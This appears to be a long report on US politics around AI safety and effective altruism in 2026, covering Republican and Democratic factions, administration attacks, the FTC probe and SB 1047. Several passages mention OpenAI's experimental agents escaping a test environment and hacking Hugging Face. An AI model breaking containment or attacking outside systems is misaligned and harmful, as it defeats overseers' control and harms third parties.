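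Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people protesting in heavy rain and wildfire smoke in Kenilworth, New Jersey. They were Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser had learned only that day of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally. Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up, which helps explain both the long list of events and the left-wing organisers. The residents were angry, but their anger wasn't especially conservative, and it was more about a building in their town than about dangerous models.

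The campaign also fits awkwardly with the AI-safety community's aims, because moving a data centre to another county does not make a model safer. Steinhauser and his wife, Randan, who also works in Republican politics, defend such protests as a way to build a coalition that will later support rules on superintelligence. Their interviewer in Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* doubted that this would work quickly enough. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, Humans First opposes a national moratorium on data centres and calls itself "pro-innovation".

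### Are the Republicans there for cover?

The Washington Examiner article on Humans First also reported a broader accusation from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda. The group said effective altruists had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover", while their staff, donors and policies remained "overwhelmingly Democratic".

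The accusation is mostly right about the donors. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* credits Moskovitz with $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats, which fits what is known of his giving. Its larger figures are less reliable. It puts the network's political giving at $611 million, 99.8% of it for Democrats, but Moskovitz accounts for only 22% of that, and the network also includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early backer of OpenAI. In a press release, Bull Moose Project tied the 99.8% to the politics of Anthropic's leaders and staff and the heads of EA organisations, but The Western Journal's breakdown of federal filings put the Republican share of donations from Anthropic's employees at 12.9% for April to June 2026.

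The group's claim that the network has already "deployed" $5.9 billion is a poor guide to the network's political spending. That total appears to include $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for malaria nets and animal welfare work.

The description of the staff is also broadly fair, because few effective altruists are on the right. The history of Humans First is stronger evidence for the accusation than any donation total, because people at a San Francisco charity designed the organisation and then looked for a conservative to lead half of it. But with Republicans in control of the White House and Congress, any group that wanted to be heard there had reason to hire Republicans.

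The policies are harder to call Democratic. The Bull Moose Project complained that the network was promoting versions of SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier-model developers, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. All five states had Republican governors and legislative majorities, so such a bill could pass only with Republican votes.

"Cover" also implies that the Republicans involved don't believe what they are saying or have no control over it. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI for more than a year before the letter. Schachtel conceded that the scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might be genuine, and wrote that the coalition's architects had "harvested" these views rather than built them.

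Some evidence also suggests that Kremer controls her own agenda. In October 2026 Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Donors around San Francisco probably didn't ask for that, since AI companies and safety groups there both recruit from abroad. However, the demand in the May letter closely matched what safety groups already wanted. The Republicans therefore seem more like allies with their own goals than people following the safety community's instructions, though that community chose some of them and helped them get started.

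Kremer replied that she was "not for sale" and that many people who attacked her had taken money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety did not respond to Transformer's questions. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, speaking for himself, said both groups wanted to stop an elite from making all the decisions. Steinhauser told Shapira that "there's a ton of money flowing into the White House from big tech".

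Several of the accusers have interests to declare. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, whose sister group promotes Trump's AI plan. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps lead the advocacy arm of a super PAC funded by AI investors. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that he did not provide a list of his groups' donors when asked. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with an organisation overseen by Trump's former chief of staff. Transformer also has an interest, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. These ties are reasons to check each side's claims, but the incorporation papers and the loan are real regardless of who mentions them.

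### What Republican voters think

Polls suggest that Republican voters are almost as worried about AI as Democratic ones. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. But the question measures general feeling about AI, and someone who worries about students using it to cheat may not want a federal regulator.

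Two polls by groups that favour regulation asked about policy. The AI Policy Institute found that 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. Kremer cites this poll, but Transformer's report of it gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), the Future of Life Institute released a survey of Republican voters on May 22, 2026, in which 79% favoured government testing of AI models before release. The institute was campaigning for that policy at the time. Testing is also easy to support when the question doesn't mention delays or competition with China.

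In the autumn of 2026, David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, reported that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk from China. He also found that 64% of all voters thought AI could plausibly threaten humanity's survival. thezvi quotes these results in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. They came just after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put AI in the news, so they may reflect a peak in public concern.

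Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. That makes it fairly safe for a Republican politician to side with Trump and the industry against what most of the party's voters tell pollsters. Some Republican politicians have begun to break with Trump. Riccardi names Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as the most notable of them in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. DeSantis is widely expected to run for president again.

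### Where the alliance breaks

International governance divides the two sides more than testing does. Many safety advocates want agreements with other countries, including China, because rules that bind only American companies would leave foreign ones free to build the same dangerous systems. The America First Policy Institute's article instead called on America and its European allies to keep China behind. George Rasley, the editor of Conservative HQ, gave another objection in the title of his piece, *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*. He would be much less worried about AI if a model held the Bible and the Constitution among its highest values, so an international body could do little to reassure him.

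Republican populists also disagree among themselves about giving Washington the power to approve models. In November 2026, after Democrats had won Congress, David Sacks argued that a federal department that approved every model would let officials put pressure on what AI can say. In a populist blog post, *The Federal Dept of AI?*, Sundance (2026) called this a "very valid concern" and compared it with Democrats' past pressure on social-media companies. Six months earlier, Kremer had asked Trump to use much the same power. Any approval system Trump created would pass to his successor, so conservatives who trust him with it may not want a Democrat to have it.

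The effective altruists who fund much of the AI-safety work also support foreign aid and animal welfare, which have little to do with AI. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* complains that the movement treats a parent's preference for their own child as a defect. A conservative who agrees can still want dangerous models tested, but is unlikely to want to join the movement.

Kremer has responded by keeping her distance, telling Transformer that until a few months earlier she "didn't even know what [effective altruism] was". This has not satisfied her critics, and by June the conservative Daily Wire had published *Fake MAGA?*, which questioned the group's credentials in Berrien. Kremer says she plans to repay the loan from the Center for AI Safety. That would end one of the group's remaining financial ties to the AI-safety community, but conservatives who object to the group's origins could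 still point to its incorporation papers.

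## Why did the Trump administration attack effective altruism by name, and did policy follow?

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, within days of Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. Officials and their allies blamed the movement for public alarm about AI but took little action against it. By December, the only reported official action affecting a group close to the movement was a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation that included METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The FTC had opened it before the attacks began.

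### Anthropic's earlier fights with the administration

David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief, was the first to make the main charge. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it and burden smaller rivals. He has also complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", in which organisations linked to effective altruism push for tougher rules. Sacks thinks such rules could make America less competitive, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

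Anthropic's next dispute with the administration suggests that the company was not seeking friendly regulation. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic to stop barring the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He threatened to end a $200 million contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose American systems to an enemy. Anthropic refused, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

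The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* blamed the refusal on effective altruism. The article argued that the Pentagon wanted only lawful uses, so a company that imposed its own limits was claiming authority over an elected government. It also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because the company had just loosened its main safety policy, citing competition, and had raised $30 billion from investors including Qatar's state investment fund.

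The charge of inconsistency is fair, but a supplier that refuses one kind of work isn't overruling the government, because the government can buy from somebody else. Anthropic's stated reasons didn't depend on effective altruism. It said that AI was too unreliable to control weapons and that no law governed its use in mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is not an effective altruist, publicly supported Anthropic's position.

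Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies, but not with the Pentagon, while the cases continued.

### The calls to slow down

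In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On July 28 about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. His thread on X had 175 million views and 27 members of Congress reposted it, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also argued that the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down.

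Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and American companies to jointly limit the speed of development. He also proposed that outside evaluators assess the risks of Anthropic's models. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within hours.

On Monday, September 14, Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over," and he called the danger "a hoax". On social media he compared it with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

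At about the same time, the X account of the Defense Department's chief technology officer posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who holds that job, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gold reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) that the post was part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

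### The White House memo

A memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an Axios report based on a copy of the memo, attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The memo is therefore good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think, but it was not a statement of government policy.

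The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried and covered abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of those topics to Dario Amodei.

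The claim about the Amodeis is exaggerated. Philosophers in Oxford and the founders of GiveWell did far more to create effective altruism, though Dario has a reputation as a key figure in its early days. The charge about foreigners misstates a real belief, because effective altruists generally value strangers abroad as much as fellow citizens, not more.

The line about shrimp also has a basis in the movement's research. DataRepublican, a pseudonymous conservative analyst who set out to map the movement's network, pointed to estimates by Rethink Priorities in which 32 shrimp have the same "moral weight" as one human. The estimates compare how strongly different animals can feel pleasure and pain, and DataRepublican acknowledged that Rethink Priorities did not present them as a measure of what a life is worth. They are still odd enough to make an effective attack, and few people will read the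 qualifications.

### What were the motives?

Officials publicly explain the attacks by arguing that effective altruists' approach to AI safety would make America fall behind China. The argument has some force against Amodei's essay, because a slowdown agreed among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. But the administration had also decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Those sales help China's AI companies more directly than anything effective altruists have proposed, so fear of China can't fully explain the attacks.

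The commercial interests of chipmakers and investors fit that decision better. Nvidia profits when companies build AI quickly, and a coordinated slowdown could cut its orders. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were already promoting a more hopeful message about AI in response to a populist backlash. Sacks invests in technology companies. But the industry was divided, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported Amodei's call. No one has shown that Huang or Nadella asked the White House to attack effective altruism.

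The midterms gave Trump's allies another reason to attack effective altruism. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Most Republican voters told pollsters they wanted some AI regulation, so attacking AI safety itself was risky. Effective altruism was an easier target because it was associated with shrimp welfare and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics saw the attack as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

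But the election doesn't explain everything, because Sacks and the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic long before the campaign. The memo also seems to have been aimed at Trump more than at voters. Curi and Caputo describe it as "drafted with Trump in mind", and some of his senior officials had reportedly been pressing for guardrails on AI. The memo's author may have wanted to weaken their case with the president.

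Anthropic's Democratic connections made matters worse. Trump's allies thought the company employed too many liberals from the Biden years and too many "strange Californians". When Anthropic's staff asked earlier in 2026 about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it. One senior official explained to Axios that "Dario's a little too weird".

Yet OpenAI had hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic, and its employees' donations favoured Democrats even more strongly. The administration didn't make Altman the face of a hostile ideology. Unlike Altman, Amodei had defied the Pentagon, and people around Trump had come to see him as the leading voice for AI safety. His essay probably triggered the September attacks, because the other grievances were months or years old. His party connections then helped Trump's allies present a disagreement about AI as a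 fight with Democrats.

### Was there a coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its investigation follows events from the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay and lists connections between the people involved. Many of the connections are grants or jobs, which are much better evidence than the Forum accounts and past romantic relationships it also lists.

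| Group and its role | Funders named by The Stanford Review | Jobs and professional ties it names |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards, which supported the July letter | None | Page Hedley was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving |
| Encode AI, which supported the July letter | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute | None |
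| METR, which co-wrote an August report on the Hugging Face attack | None directly | Began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center; Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the report, used to work at Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research, which co-wrote the same report | Coefficient Giving, FTX Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute | Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, previously worked with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity |

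These connections show that the groups share funders and professional circles, which is unsurprising because a few donors have paid for most of the AI-safety community's work. That doesn't establish that the groups were following a plan, since a funder can support two groups that never discuss strategy. The Stanford Review published no donor instructions, shared schedule or messages in which the groups agreed on what each would do.

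Some of the connections are weaker than the article suggests. It mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director of Longview. It links Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to Anthropic because he donated to a super PAC that gets most of its money from Public First, but people who support the same candidates haven't necessarily coordinated. The article also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but does not run.

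The evidence is stronger for the publicity around Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted him, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI catastrophe. Coxon must have arranged the interview in advance, and some advocates very probably knew what was coming.

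This kind of coordination is fairly ordinary. Whistleblowers and companies often give a newspaper an interview before an announcement and tell sympathetic people when to look for it. It would matter more if Coxon had hidden a payment for his resignation or if an organisation had told him what to write, but The Stanford Review offers no evidence of either. The Review also can't explain the July letter as the work of effective altruists alone. The letter had far more signatures than there are Anthropic employees known to have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, so most signatories probably had other reasons to worry.

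The broader claim that the crisis was manufactured is even harder to believe. Effective altruists did not make OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Advocates took advantage of a real security failure, as environmentalists do after an oil spill. Altman and Musk, who are rivals and have no obvious loyalty to the movement, also endorsed Amodei's essay.

DataRepublican's argument was more philosophical. In the essay introducing the mapping project, the analyst argued that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because any chance multiplied by an infinite loss justifies drastic action. On this account, they would accept coercion, centralised power or an alliance with China if that reduced the risk.

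Some longtermist arguments have this structure, but Coxon's warning was about people alive today and doesn't depend on those arguments. DataRepublican's example of experiments that make viruses more dangerous helps the other side. Many conservatives oppose such experiments, even when they might prevent a pandemic, because a small chance of a leak could kill millions. People who reason that way about viruses can reach the same conclusion about AI without joining effective altruism. The essay infers from effective altruists' philosophy what they would do "by any means necessary", but doesn't show that they have done it.

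The most serious allegation was about how the evaluator METR is funded. In a post on X on the day Trump called AI risk a hoax, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argued that METR's funders depended on that wealth, so METR could not risk harming Anthropic. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for Congress to investigate.

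The phrase is wrong even by Bass's own account, which describes charitable grants rather than payments from Anthropic. METR also refuses Anthropic's money. But if a foundation's wealth rises with Anthropic's share price, the groups it supports have some reason to avoid damaging the company, even if nobody asks them to. An evaluator in that position would be tempted to play down dangers in Anthropic's models, whereas Bass accused the network of exaggerating danger. He tried to reconcile the two by arguing that alarm creates hype for the models. In September, however, the alarm mostly brought Anthropic political trouble as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

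### How the movement and Anthropic replied

Peter Singer, whose essay on the drowning child helped inspire effective altruism, gave the angriest reply. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer 2026), he called the attacks "bad faith" and contrasted the movement's record with the administration's foreign-aid cuts. He said donors had directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that he expected to save over 340,000 lives. He added that he was not a "doomer", and that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted.

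The figures are good evidence against the claim that effective altruists care only about shrimp or imaginary future people, but not against the complaint about influence. Singer wrote that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. Sacks had been saying something close to this, but he considers that influence harmful, whereas Singer is proud of it.

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it should explain them better, Khaleej Times reported in November. By then the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the conservative Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Robinson saw the attention as a chance to be more open. He pointed to attendance at a mid-October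 conference in New York as a sign that the movement was recovering from Bankman-Fried's fraud.

Robinson also said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He is right about the movement as a whole, but he was poorly placed to make the point because he had been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it good that effective altruism has no spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a spokesperson to respond, officials were free in September to describe the movement before most Americans had heard from anyone in it.

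Anthropic mainly tried to distance itself from effective altruism. The Amodeis denied being effective altruists, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also stressed AI's benefits. These answers may have been sensible for a company about to list on the stock market, but they did little to help the movement. They also didn't address the administration's main charge, of pushing for harmful regulation, which someone can do without being an effective altruist.

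### What the public thinks of effective altruism

Singer compared Trump's net approval rating of minus 26 points with a finding in The Economist that effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with its ideas. The comparison is unfair, because almost every American has an opinion of Trump, while people who know effective altruism may have looked into it because they already found it attractive. They also probably lean Democratic, because more Democrats than Republicans have heard of the movement. The finding is weak evidence of what voters think of effective altruism if they first heard of it in a headline about shrimp.

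A voter can want AI companies to slow down and still dislike effective altruism, as many of the Republican activists who want federal testing do. Singer noted that more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development and concluded that effective altruists were in step with the public. He is right on that issue, but the administration's attacks may still hurt the movement's reputation without making anyone less worried about AI.

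### What the government did

On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord to guard against it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The six companies promised to set up internal controls, have outsiders audit their safety work and involve their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The audit promise resembled Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

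The accord is voluntary. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explained that the order places no duties on private companies either. Trump later wrote on social media that the White House considered anyone who kept using the old term "THE ENEMY", although the order contains no penalties. But the law firm warned that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what courts and regulators regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

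In December the administration and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies also agreed to announce controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That goal responds directly to the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. The companies made a weaker commitment on boards, agreeing only that they "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. All of these are promises to the president, and a company that misses the dates would not be breaking a law.

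The administration also created a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, three weeks after the administration had mocked fears of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton has to prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

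Within days the Force accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Force responded with a mandate for the whole industry to immediately report and fix safety incidents. Safety advocates had long wanted companies to report incidents. But a White House group can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so the mandate depends on agencies with their own powers, such as the FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Force.

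The FTC's investigation is the most forceful of these measures. On October 14 the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and Curi's source said it also planned to make senior executives testify. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, such as misleading claims about a product's safety, so neither company's views on effective altruism would normally affect the result. The FTC treated OpenAI the same way as Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that it was simply punishing Trump's critics.

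Unlike the other targets, METR doesn't sell AI models. An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the commission was investigating AI companies, and Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covered the nonprofit. METR's inclusion looked political because it came to light about two weeks after Bass had attacked the group by name. A more innocent explanation is that the FTC wanted evidence from METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's consumer-protection powers generally don't extend to genuine charities, but it can demand documents from anyone who might have evidence. In mid-October the commission still planned to send demands to outside AI organisations at a later date. Even without an accusation, a demand could cost a small nonprofit a lot in legal fees and make companies more nervous about sharing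 information with it.

Other groups funded by effective altruists had more reason to worry about what the administration might do next. Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump was considering an executive order to label some nonprofits as supporters of terrorism and immediately suspend their tax exemption. Under the 2003 law behind the plan, a group can't challenge the suspension in tax proceedings. The likely targets were left-leaning groups such as George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, not effective altruist ones.

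The order would still set a dangerous precedent for any charity the president dislikes. A 2025 memorandum had already linked domestic terrorism to "hostility towards those who hold traditional American views on family, religion, and morality", and the September memo accused effective altruists of putting shrimp before families. Trump chose Stephen Miller, the main architect of the 2025 memorandum, as his chief of staff on the day the newspaper reported the plan.

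Republican allies of the administration will also find it harder to use Congress against the movement. From January, Democrats will control the committees in both chambers and their subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the inquiries members were discussing in late November concerned Google, Nvidia's chips and technology contractors for the Department of Homeland Security. Bass demanded a congressional investigation of Anthropic and its charities, which would now need Democratic support.

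## Where do Democrats stand on effective altruism and its AI agenda?

Most Democrats in Congress want stricter rules for AI, and several incoming committee leaders support the tests and audits that the AI-safety community has sought for years. But the party is not an ally of effective altruism. Left-wing magazines attacked the movement years before Trump's officials did. When strong AI-safety bills reached Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one and Kathy Hochul of New York weakened another before signing it.

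### What different Democrats want

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores have done the most to turn the AI-safety community's ideas into law. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and in November he won a seat in the US House. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act but lost his congressional primary in June. Manny Rutinel, who will also enter the House, helped write a Colorado law that mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. His proposals for Congress are closer to Wiener's. They include independent reviews before major model releases, mandatory reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First supported all three men.

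Some progressives want to go further. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted her message with the word "Yes!" Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, so an AI regulator with similar powers could block a model's release.

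A pause would please only part of the AI-safety community. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a dispute between advocates who want companies to stop advancing AI and others who want the most responsible companies to stay ahead. Ansari's position fits the first group. The second group's strategy needs companies like Anthropic to succeed, which is hard for progressives who distrust large companies to support.

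Many Democrats also want limits on data centres, usually because of electricity bills rather than dangerous models. Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, and that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity. Delays on that scale could slow the training of new models, but they would also slow harmless uses of AI and wouldn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

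Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey co-chairs the commission on AI and the "innovation economy" that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries launched in late 2025. Think Big, the Democratic arm of the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future, has endorsed but not funded Gottheimer and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced models that critics say would override state laws. Democrats like these may accept federal rules, particularly if the rules replace stricter state ones.

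Several of the industry's political strategists are Democrats too. An opinion article in Common Dreams by Guardrails, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, accused the party of playing both sides. It named Chris Lehane, a Clinton White House veteran who runs OpenAI's political strategy, and Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom who now works on policy for OpenAI. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, was once Chuck Schumer's press secretary. These careers show that the industry has easy access to Democratic leaders, but they don't show that it controls them. Anthropic also lobbies heavily, spending $3.53 million at the federal level in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

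Party leaders have mostly treated AI as a cost-of-living issue. Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, said two days after the election that protecting households from the energy costs of data centres would be one of his priorities. That is sensible politics because, in a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

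### The left's case against effective altruism

Left-wing critics object most strongly to the movement's rich supporters. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The movement's early advice lends this some support, because it encouraged some graduates to "earn to give" by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. William MacAskill suggested this to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student.

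Anthropic is now a more important example. Its founders decided that if someone was going to build dangerous AI, it should be people who took the danger seriously. Acting on that belief also made them billionaires. The Economist leader carried by Hindustan Times pointed out that effective altruists who helped start AI companies had probably sped up the technology by adding competition. The founders have pledged to give most of their money away, but this doesn't answer the left's complaint, because they would still choose where it goes.

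Critics also say that the movement avoids causes that would threaten its donors. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* describes an economist who posted an essay on the EA Forum titled "Inequality is a problem for EA and economic growth". Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy found a mistake in the spreadsheet, and the economist changed "problem" to "(small) problem". This is weak evidence of bias, since an author should revise a conclusion after finding an error. Stronger evidence in the same article comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Months before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, she complained that effective altruists had to listen to him "because he's the one with all the money".

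The other main complaint is that focusing on remote risks draws attention away from present suffering. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argued that money and talent are limited, so devoting them to the distant future means asking people alive today to make sacrifices. Donors do face this tradeoff, since a dollar spent on AI research can't also buy a malaria net. The tradeoff is less obvious in government policy, since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed both remote risks and present harms.

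Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accused the movement of spending a growing share of its money on effective altruists. Its example was Manifund, a funding body that had just hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over Bankman-Fried's fraud. The accusation has some merit for AI safety, where donors and grantees often know each other. But it doesn't fit global health, where Coefficient Giving's money for GiveWell mostly goes to charities that help poor people abroad.

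None of these critics took Trump's side in September. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) attributed the president's hostility mainly to his fear of a falling stock market, and mocked Breitbart's claim that "far-left" billionaires were using the movement to take control of AI. But The Nation, in its summary of the article, called the movement's excesses "far worse" than gloom about AI.

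Effective altruists usually reply by defending the basic idea. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argued that reasonable people can disagree about how to carry it out but that everyone should share the goal of helping others as well as possible. MacAskill made a similar distinction in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Mounk, and complained that people confuse the idea with utilitarianism. Both are right that the idea is hard to oppose, but defending it doesn't answer the left's complaint, which is about an actual movement with particular donors.

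A better reply is that effective altruists do redistribute wealth, from rich people in rich countries to some of the poorest people in the world. Critics answer that charity leaves unjust institutions in place. When effective altruists respond by funding political campaigns, other critics object that private wealth is buying influence. Both objections are reasonable, but no philanthropist could satisfy both. The methods that made GiveWell persuasive don't help much in politics, because nobody can run a controlled trial of a federal AI law.

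The AI bills are effective altruism's strongest defence, because they restrict some of the richest companies in the world, and most of those companies fought them. Effective altruists and the left have also worked together best on these bills.

### California's SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, include a way to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

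In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, usually by helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode came from the AI-safety community. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against inequality and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill. It included a plan for a public computing cluster that universities and small companies could use.

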